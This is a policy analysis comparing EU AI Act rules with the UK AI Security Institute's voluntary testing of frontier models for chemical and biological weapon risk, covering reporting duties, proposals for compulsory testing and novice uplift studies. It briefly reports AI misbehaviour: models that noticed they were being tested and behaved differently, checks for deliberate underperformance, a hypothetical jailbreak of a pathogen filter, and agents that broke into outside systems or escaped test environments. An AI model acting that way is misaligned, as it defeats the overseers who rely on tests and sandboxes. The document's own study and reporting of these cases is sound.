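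Suppose someone uses Linden to make a toxin, and a person dies. The company must send the AI Office an initial report within 10 days of learning that Linden was involved. It has 15 days if the victim is seriously ill but survives. If the police arrest the poisoner before anyone is harmed, the case counts as a near miss, for which the Code sets no reporting deadline. The company may still have to update its Model Report, but only within "a reasonable amount of time". A firmer deadline would make sense for near misses involving weapons, because a failed attempt may be the only warning before a successful one.

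### Who signed, and what refusal changes

OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the two on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

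The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code. If Meta offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has the same four duties as OpenAI. It must persuade the Commission that its own means of meeting them are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to the Code. xAI signed only part of the Code, but its commitments on weapons are the same as a full signatory's because the chapters it left out don't cover weapons.

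Refusing to sign the Code also has practical disadvantages. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) expected companies outside the Code to face closer scrutiny. According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office promised signatories a year's grace and said it would be more lenient towards them when considering later proceedings and fines. This gave cautious companies a good reason to sign, even if they disliked parts of the text.

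Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Under Article 55, developers who follow a formal European technical standard would be legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers their duties. Until such a standard exists, they can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. A signatory that ran poor biology tests and called them state-of-the-art could still be in breach.

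### Why supporters want duties in law

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting call their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are hardly neutral, but the other frameworks in July 2025 were mostly voluntary. Soder and Prović compared these frameworks for interface, a policy institute in Berlin. (Prović works at the AI Office, although the brief gives the authors' own views.) At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, leading developers promised to test models before release and to stop developing any they couldn't make safe. The promises came with no oversight and little detail about how to carry them out.

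Soder and Prović found that these frameworks broadly agreed on what developers should do. Almost all called for risk management, testing, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny. In their view, the Code's contribution was to "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms". It is also more specific than the others about which risks to assess, when to assess them and what to document. On this account, the EU asks developers for little that they hadn't already accepted in principle, and makes it harder for them to back out.

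A legal duty also applies to companies that would never volunteer. The rules cover anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a developer in China or California that has no agreement with any government institute has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats every version that a company builds from the same large training run as one model, a later release with a new name could also qualify for the delay.

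Supporters also expect a law to hold up better than a promise under commercial pressure. Suppose tests show that Linden needs another two months of work on its safeguards, while a rival is about to release a similar model. If only its own policy required the delay, Linden could rewrite it. Under the Act, the rival has the same duties, so waiting is less of a disadvantage, and Linden's lawyers have a reason to side with its safety staff.

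I'd be cautious about that last argument if I were a minister, because the Code lets companies revise their Frameworks.

A developer in a hurry could raise the threshold for its middle tier and decide that Linden no longer reaches it. But it would have to record the change and its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office, so officials could at least question the decision.

The third part of the argument is enforcement. Soder and Prović contrast the Commission, which can impose fines and take a model off the market, with AISI, which is a technical partner to industry. They also think Model Reports and incident records from several companies could show which risk assessments predicted trouble and which safeguards worked, and that other governments could learn from them.

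All this depends on the Commission resisting political and industry pressure. According to Torchio and Goodger, American officials tried to influence the Code while experts were drafting it, and industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. The final text cut back the whistleblower provisions in earlier drafts. Soder and Prović add that developers have threatened to delay their European releases. Soder and Prović were encouraged, however, by reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had refused to negotiate over the EU's digital rules in trade talks with Washington.

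### Vagueness, paperwork and slow revision

The Code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "acceptable". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, but that definition doesn't help a company decide whether to spend another month on biology tests. Vague terms also make enforcement harder. To challenge the release of Linden, the AI Office would have to show that the company's idea of an acceptable risk was unreasonable, even though the company had written the criteria and knew the model better than the Office did.

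Soder and Prović reply that regulators of a fast-moving technology have no perfect option. Precise rules may be out of date before they apply, while loose ones leave companies unsure what is required. A 2025 rule that named particular biology tests might by now oblige developers to run tests that every new model passes. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as those methods improve. This is a reasonable defence of flexible testing rules, but it works less well for the risk tiers, where the EU could have set a common minimum for CBRN and let developers choose how to measure it.

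A signatory writes a Framework and reviews it at least once a year, produces and updates Model Reports, and keeps documentation for at least ten years after release. This is considerable paperwork, and critics can reasonably worry that a company will produce an impressive file about a badly tested model. The random samples and the outside evaluators' reports give the AI Office some protection against that, if its staff read them.

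The burden is lighter than the list suggests. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had similar safety policies before the Code existed. A company can cover several models in one report when their assessments are closely linked, and it needn't repeat work that is still valid. Smaller companies can supply less detail. The cost of documenting the tests is unlikely to be decisive for a company that can afford to train a model on this scale.

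Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators or forecasts of future models, and Torchio and Goodger report that some experts also think the Code stretches the Act's principles. The Commission can answer that the Code is optional. But a company that designs its own method won't know whether the method is adequate until the Commission has assessed it, so refusing the Code probably increases the uncertainty that Meta objected to.

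The number of companies the rules will cover is also uncertain. The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. Soder and Prović counted roughly 33 models above the computing threshold in July 2025 and saw a mismatch with that figure, but one developer can have several models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The chairs worried more about growth, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add capability tests. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act.

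Changing the Code is slower. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has said it will consider formal updates at least that often, and faster guidance if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. Two years is a long time in this field. In July 2025, the chairs cited OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

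Torchio and Goodger mainly criticise the timing of the full Model Report. It isn't due until release, so they warn that regulators may discover a dangerous new capability too late. They want developers to send interim reports earlier, and they want the whistleblower protections restored. The final text mentions telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. For legal protection, the Code relies on existing EU law, which Soder and Prović think probably wouldn't protect an employee in the United States, where many of the relevant people work. The Commission encourages companies to talk to it informally while they are still training a model, but this depends on the companies' goodwill, much as AISI does.

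The chairs themselves worried about who would enforce their work. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, almost three times the 36 available when enforcement began, and cited AISI as the example to follow. AISI had a team that approached experts directly, travelling to California to meet them, and it paid them unusually well for government work. The chairs warned that unless the AI Office made similar changes, many of the people Europe needed would go to AISI instead.

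## The case for making government testing compulsory

Some British politicians and researchers want AISI to keep testing AI models but want to end developers' right to refuse. AISI currently can't make a company hand over a model, and if it finds something alarming, it can only give advice. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie criticises both limits and counts help with a biological weapon among the harms the government should be able to prevent.

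In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern about suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused access and report its reasons, which would have put pressure on developers without a new law.

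AISI's access has improved since then. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek reported. That list doesn't include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Four kinds of compulsion

People who call for compulsory testing may want a duty to hand over every powerful model before release, a power to demand access when there is cause for concern, a power to block a release, or mandatory testing by private evaluators. They may also say that AISI should have a "statutory footing", which needn't involve any of these. Parliament could establish AISI in law and protect its independence while leaving developers free to refuse it access.

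In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, recommended requiring developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. If such a law covered Linden, the imaginary model in the previous section, AISI would receive it before release even if its developer had never signed an agreement with the government. AISI could also publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the developer's next model. But the developer could still release Linden whatever AISI found. The EU has no equivalent duty, and the AI Office examines a model itself only if it decides to run an evaluation.

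The law would need to make the developer hand over versions of Linden with fewer safeguards as well as the public one. eWeek notes that it would also have to specify whether testers get the bare model or an agent with tools and network access. Updates are another difficulty because, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out in *AI & Human Rights*, developers keep changing their AI and never release a final version. Testing every small update would overwhelm the testers, but if the law covered only models with new names, developers could easily avoid it by keeping the old name.

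A power to demand access would be more selective. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government could leave routine testing voluntary and use such a power only when a company refused or a concern arose. The power could also cover models already on sale.

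This is the closest of the four to the EU's evaluation power, although a British law could state plainly that it applied before release, whereas the AI Act does not. Its weakness is that officials would need a reason for concern, which in biology may come only from testing. If Linden had become much better at diagnosing failed experiments, the change might look from the outside like any other upgrade.

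A power to block releases would let the government enforce changes based on test results. If AISI found a universal jailbreak in Linden's filter for questions about pathogens, it could currently only urge the company to wait. With the new power, officials could block Linden's release until the company fixed the filter. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but the model doesn't need official approval before release.

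The human rights committee and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would both give the blocking power to a new oversight body and keep AISI as a tester. The business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill later that autumn. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the business committee wants a regulator able to delay or prohibit a release and to pause high-risk training and testing. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, using AISI's evidence.

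A power to block a model's release can work as a licence or a veto. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until the testers finish. Under a veto, it goes on sale unless somebody objects in time, so it could be released simply because the testers are slow or overworked. The human rights committee favours prior approval for high-risk systems, which is safer but could delay releases if the government has too few biologists to do the testing.

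Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing by private evaluators in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan in which qualified third parties would test models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to aircraft inspection. Anthropic addressed the plan to the US Congress. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the AI Act, if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

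Private evaluators could test more models than AISI can, but AISI would gain nothing unless the law gave it a role, such as approving the evaluators or checking their work. The EU's Code of Practice already asks for external evaluators, with exceptions, but leaves the release decision to the developer. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could overrule that decision. Biological and chemical weapons are probably the hardest subject for private firms to test, because they lack the state's classified knowledge. If developers chose and paid the firms, the firms would also have a reason to avoid harsh findings.

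### What the government has promised

Compulsory testing had support in Parliament before Labour took office. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, although it thought fears that AI threatened human existence were exaggerated (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)).

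Labour's manifesto that year promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In office, the party agreed with MPs that Britain needed an AI-specific law and said it would consult on one shortly. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. So even the early promise didn't clearly amount to compulsory testing. LabourList complained that there was still no bill by December 2025.

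Ministers began to defend the voluntary arrangement on its merits. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked Narayan to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect public safety. He replied by describing AISI's voluntary work with developers (Parallel Parliament). In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that close collaboration with the companies was "the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

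When Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights the following month, Baroness Chakrabarti put it to him that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. He replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". Regulators could enforce the law after release, he said, while AISI helped companies to reduce risks beforehand. When she asked which regulators could block a system, he gave the example of conditions on automated decision-making, which do not concern weapons. The comparison with the internet suits most uses of AI, but medicine is a closer comparison for biological and chemical risk, because checking compliance after a biological attack would be too late.

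By August, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, Narayan was less firm. IBTimes UK reported that he told Reuters Britain could regulate if the voluntary arrangement no longer protected the public. He gave no criteria for deciding when that had happened.

In October he turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres and some IT companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said amendments would deal with AI-powered threats and loss of control over AI, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in ITPro that the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and leave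 out AI companies. None of the announced changes would oblige a developer to let AISI test a model for biological or chemical risk.

Some peers wanted to add a "kill switch" to the same bill, a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres or AI systems to shut down. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office rejected this on the grounds that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. Ministers have been more willing to consider legislation on synthetic DNA, as The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August.

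The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November 2026. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget provided another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences. At the start of December, AISI had more money and the prime minister's attention, but developers could still decline its help with evaluation.

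### What compulsion might cost

One fear is that developers would release their models later in Britain, or not at all. Soder and Prović reported that companies have threatened to delay European releases, but such threats are easy to make while a law is under negotiation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code. Britain is a much smaller market, though, so a company might accept rules from the EU that it would reject from the British government. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, responded to Narayan's October speech by warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Her view is common in the industry, but Infosecurity Magazine reports no figures from her to support it.

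A short delay may matter less than companies suggest. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Anthropic chose that delay, and a company would resent one that officials imposed, but a few weeks of government testing would be unlikely to ruin it.

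A company that stayed out of Britain altogether would do more damage. People abroad could still misuse its model, and a contagious pathogen made overseas could reach Britain. AISI might also know less about the model than it does now. The Cabinet Office's argument against the kill switch applies here too. A British ban on Linden would protect Britain from a foreign attacker only if it persuaded the developer to fix the model everywhere.

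The doubt about leverage has better evidence. According to The Indian Express, Britain is home to no major AI developer, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. In July 2026 researchers told MPs that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced systems, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Two months later the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. A duty to submit models before a British release would not have given AISI access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model outside the United States. If Washington forbade a company to share a model that London required it to submit, the company would almost certainly obey Washington.

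But voluntary testing has the same problem, since a willing company can't share a model either if its own government objects. Narayan himself said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Compulsion would help most where a developer wants British customers, has no order from Washington against sharing its model and prefers not to be tested. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens, because ministers have named only some of the models AISI receives.

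Critics also say that compulsion would end the informal sharing that makes AISI's work valuable. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for an independent AISI without regulatory powers and treats turning it into a regulator as a threat. If testing were compulsory, Linden's developer might send the model with a lawyer's letter and answer only the questions it had to.

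Nobody has tested this claim, but Anthropic's request for mandatory testing is some evidence against it. The company shares a great deal with AISI and evidently doesn't think compulsion would make testing useless, though it may also expect such a law to be a heavier burden on less careful rivals. The AI Office in Brussels will provide a better test, because it can now fine developers. If they become noticeably less candid with it, the critics will have a much stronger case.

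Both parliamentary committees try to limit the damage by separating the tester from the regulator. This would help only partly, because the regulator would rely on AISI's evidence, and a developer would know that showing AISI a weakness might delay a model's release days later. Parliament could let AISI withhold from the regulator some of what developers volunteer, but withholding a serious finding about a biological weapon would be hard to defend.

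A legal power to demand access, used only when a developer refuses it, would put the least strain on the government's relationships with developers, because it would barely affect companies that kept cooperating. Ministers say they will legislate if voluntary testing fails. If they wait for a developer to refuse before they start, its model could be on sale for months before Parliament passes a law.

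## Which regime learns more about chemical and biological capabilities

AISI has published part of what it has learned about how far AI models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Independent trials help to interpret its findings, though one seems at first to contradict them. The European Commission started later and has said little publicly about the chemical and biological information it receives.

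### What AISI's tests found

The main public record is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the newest released in October 2025. Until then, AISI had shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

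| Test | What the model had to do | Human experts | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | Answer more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject | 38% in biology, 48% in chemistry | Up to 60% above the experts in biology, with chemistry catching up |
| Protocol writing | Write full laboratory instructions for three tasks | PhD-level experts; AISI shows models' scores relative to theirs | First feasible instructions in late 2024; now better than the experts |
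| Plasmid design | Find DNA sequences online and put them together | No comparison given | Can find the sequences, but struggle to finish the design |
| Troubleshooting from text | Work out why an experiment failed | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting from images | Answer a beginner's questions about pictures from the laboratory | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | First beat the experts in mid-2025 |

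The gains in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. On the biology questions, the experts scored 38%, so a 60% gain means the best model scored about 61%. On biology troubleshooting, the best models scored a little over 80%, compared with the experts' 44%.

AISI's experts had PhDs in relevant subjects or comparable professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know a lot about weapons treaties but very little about why a cell culture died. Even a working biologist knows only one part of the subject well, while the questions range from designing experiments to reading the output of specialised software. A model could therefore outscore the average expert overall and still do worse than a good virologist on questions about viruses.

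The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology. A leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as one reason to study what happens when novices use these models.

In its protocol tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI models for step-by-step instructions for three laboratory tasks, one each from bacteriology, virology and chemistry. AI graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that the instructions lacked something essential and would fail. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to make sure that instructions with good scores worked. This is some of the most valuable evidence AISI has published, because most tests of AI models don't include laboratory work, but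 it doesn't show that a beginner could follow the instructions.

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. In the easier version of the plasmid test, AISI gave the model the database references for the sequences it needed. In the harder version, the model had to work out which fragments of a virus it needed and then find them. Models found the sequences even in the harder version but made mistakes such as joining them in the wrong order. AISI thinks AI might still cut a specialist's design work from weeks to days.

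The image test comes closest to measuring the help a beginner would want. AISI asked, in a novice's words, about problems a novice would meet while following a protocol, such as spotting contamination or reading an instrument. Until shortly before mid-2025, models gave much worse answers than a PhD student in the right laboratory would have, but now a person who can't name a problem can photograph it instead.

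AISI doesn't name the models or disclose the details of its most sensitive tasks. Publishing the tasks could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass them. Withholding the models' names is harder to justify on security grounds, and without them readers can't tell whether one company is far ahead or several are close together. AISI's charts also track the best model so far, so readers learn little about the rest.

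The scores may understate what the models can do. AISI often couldn't train the models further on a task, as a determined attacker might, and it didn't give them unlimited computing time. A model might also underperform on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models reasoning about deliberately doing badly and found none, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

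### The novice study and its odds ratio

AISI also measured uplift directly. It asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a live virus in the laboratory. Some had AI models and the rest had only the internet. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", an easy mistake that treats odds as probability.

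Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10 people in 100 succeed without AI, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 0.52, or a 34% chance of success, so AI would have made success a little over three times as likely. If half the people succeed without AI, the odds rise from 1 to 4.7 and about 82% succeed, which is less than twice as many. Success could not become five times as likely in that case, because the chance of success would have to be 250%.

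The formula is p′ = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p), where p is the chance without AI, OR is the odds ratio and p′ is the chance with AI. The table applies it to three values of p and to both ends of AISI's interval.

| Success without AI | With AI, odds ratio 2.8 | With AI, odds ratio 4.7 | With AI, odds ratio 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% | 47% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

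AISI gives neither the number of participants nor the success rate of the group without AI, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the truth. The difference matters to a minister because 19 out of 20 novices still fail with AI in the top row, while half of them succeed with the internet alone in the bottom row. If the bottom row is right, the government might do better to worry about what is online. Even at the low end of the interval, AI made a real difference to what these people could write.

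### Two independent trials

Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the practical work.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

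The participants received no instruction in the biology. They had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included unnecessary items, and they had to work out the rest. The core series of tasks was to keep human cells alive, assemble two plasmids and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers chose these tasks to stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

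Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference this small.

AISI's study found an odds ratio of 4.7 for writing. If AI had increased the odds of completing the laboratory work by as much, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. Hong and colleagues' results rule out an effect that large on the core sequence, at the usual level of statistical confidence, but not a smaller one. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

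AI helped with some of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a post hoc analysis and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

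The small effect surprised many experts, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the research group that ran the trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The records of participants' questions suggest some reasons. The models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling the plasmids. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a picture was often the best way to ask for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching others. The AI group also became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping.

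People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. AISI reported the opposite from its own laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with the help of AI and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures for those studies. The correlation between consulting AI and succeeding could appear even if AI didn't help, since persistent people probably ask more questions and finish more experiments.

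Hong and colleagues received funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers that might welcome a reassuring result. Each funder had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before participants began work, which made it hard to switch to a more favourable one later.

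In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, AI helped novices solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

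Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. This is a small group to represent novices in general, and some of them had experience evaluating AI models. The 4.16 figure isn't comparable with AISI's 4.7, because 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy and 4.7 is a ratio of odds.

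The novices with AI beat biology experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. AI gave less of an advantage on a long virology task, probably because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, according to a summary by Scale AI, the company that led the study. Much of AI's help to novices may come from finding the right paper and making sense of it.

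The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. The novices ignored good answers or didn't know what to ask. A tester who only questioned the models would have missed this and overestimated what the novices could do.

### Why these results can all be right

Each study measured a different part of a long project. AISI and Zhang et al. found that AI helped novices a great deal with knowledge and written plans. Hong et al. found that it helped much less when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, starts from the observation that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

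Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 10% chance of writing a feasible plan and a 5% chance of then carrying it out successfully. The chance of doing both is 0.5%. If AI raises the first figure to 34% and leaves the second alone, the chance of doing both rises to 1.7%. A trial with 153 people would still show almost everyone failing. But the chance of success has more than tripled, which could matter if thousands of people tried.

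The laboratory trial does not rule out biological risk from AI, and a test of expert questions does not show that any novice with a chatbot can make a virus. Hong and colleagues left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Some of the errors in the laboratory trial came from the models, and a newer model might give the right DNA sequence where its predecessor gave a wrong one. Newer models may also be better at reading photographs, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. None of this improves users' manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do, and nobody can extrapolate the effect of today's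 models from the 2025 results.

The three uplift studies also tested only novices, and only on biology. A trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step may be more dangerous than a novice. AISI tested models' knowledge of chemistry, but neither it nor the independent researchers published a comparable study of how much AI helps novices with chemical work. This is a serious gap because Aum Shinrikyo's successful weapon was chemical.

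### What reaches the Commission

The Commission's main source should be developers' Model Reports, which could contain information that AISI never sees, such as a company's internal uplift studies. Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the models gave them noticeable help with acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, that finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. Reporting such a study to the AI Office would not remove that limitation.

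The AI Office can also ask questions. Mondaq dates the office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026, while the lawyer Mätzler dated them to 24 August. Some of the questions concerned the security of models, independent testing and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq mentions no questions specifically about chemistry or biology.

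The Office could still learn something useful about weapons from the questions about independent testing. If a company replied that it had found no qualified evaluator for biology, the Office would know that nobody outside the company had checked its results. The same answer from several companies would show that Europe had a shortage of evaluators.

The companies replied, and the AI Office began to analyse the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

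Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, explained the new questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies do report incidents but the Commission lacks an overall view, and admitted it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also reports her view that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

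This admission is awkward for a regime that relies on developers' reports, but the Commission had held its new powers for only three months, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Britain imposes no equivalent duty to report incidents to AISI.

The incidents Virkkunen described involved hacking, and biological misuse would probably be harder to discover. A company may notice a break-in and disclose it, but someone who gets a chatbot's help with a toxin has every reason to keep quiet. If the developer's filters miss the conversation, the developer has nothing to report. Incident reports may help the Commission understand an attack afterwards, but the Commission is unlikely to learn from them in advance what a model can do.

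The Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model by issuing a warning, and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. These powers would be most useful if a biologist on the panel noticed something worrying in a published model. They are less useful for a model that nobody outside the company has used, since the panel has no automatic access to it.

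### The Commission's contractors

The Commission has also started to buy the expertise it lacks. In its 2025 tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, it sought help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the tender was worth €9.08 million and that the first of its six parts concerned CBRN risks. SamuelK (2025), who works for a company that advises bidders, puts the CBRN part at €1.8 million in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

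FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it leads the winning team. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors will contribute, including Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats.

Over three years, the team will work with the AI Office to determine how an attacker might use AI, what level of capability should cause alarm and how to test for it. The team will also assess leading models itself. The tender asked for new tests that only the Commission would hold and, on request, more demanding work that could include uplift studies. If the Commission orders an uplift study, it will get evidence, independent of the developer, of how people actually perform when using AI.

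SecureBio (2026) says that it will supply existing biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It will also measure how human experts score on the tests, so that the AI Office can compare models with them. SecureBio staff co-wrote the paper on the computer-based novice trial, so they know that a model's score can differ from what people achieve using the model. SecureBio's part of the work covers only biology, and the team's expertise on chemical weapons seems to rest mainly with Nemesys Insights.

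If the contract price was close to the one in the tender, the Commission is paying around €600,000 a year for this help. AISI's budget of £66 million a year covers every kind of AI risk, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the British effort is much larger.

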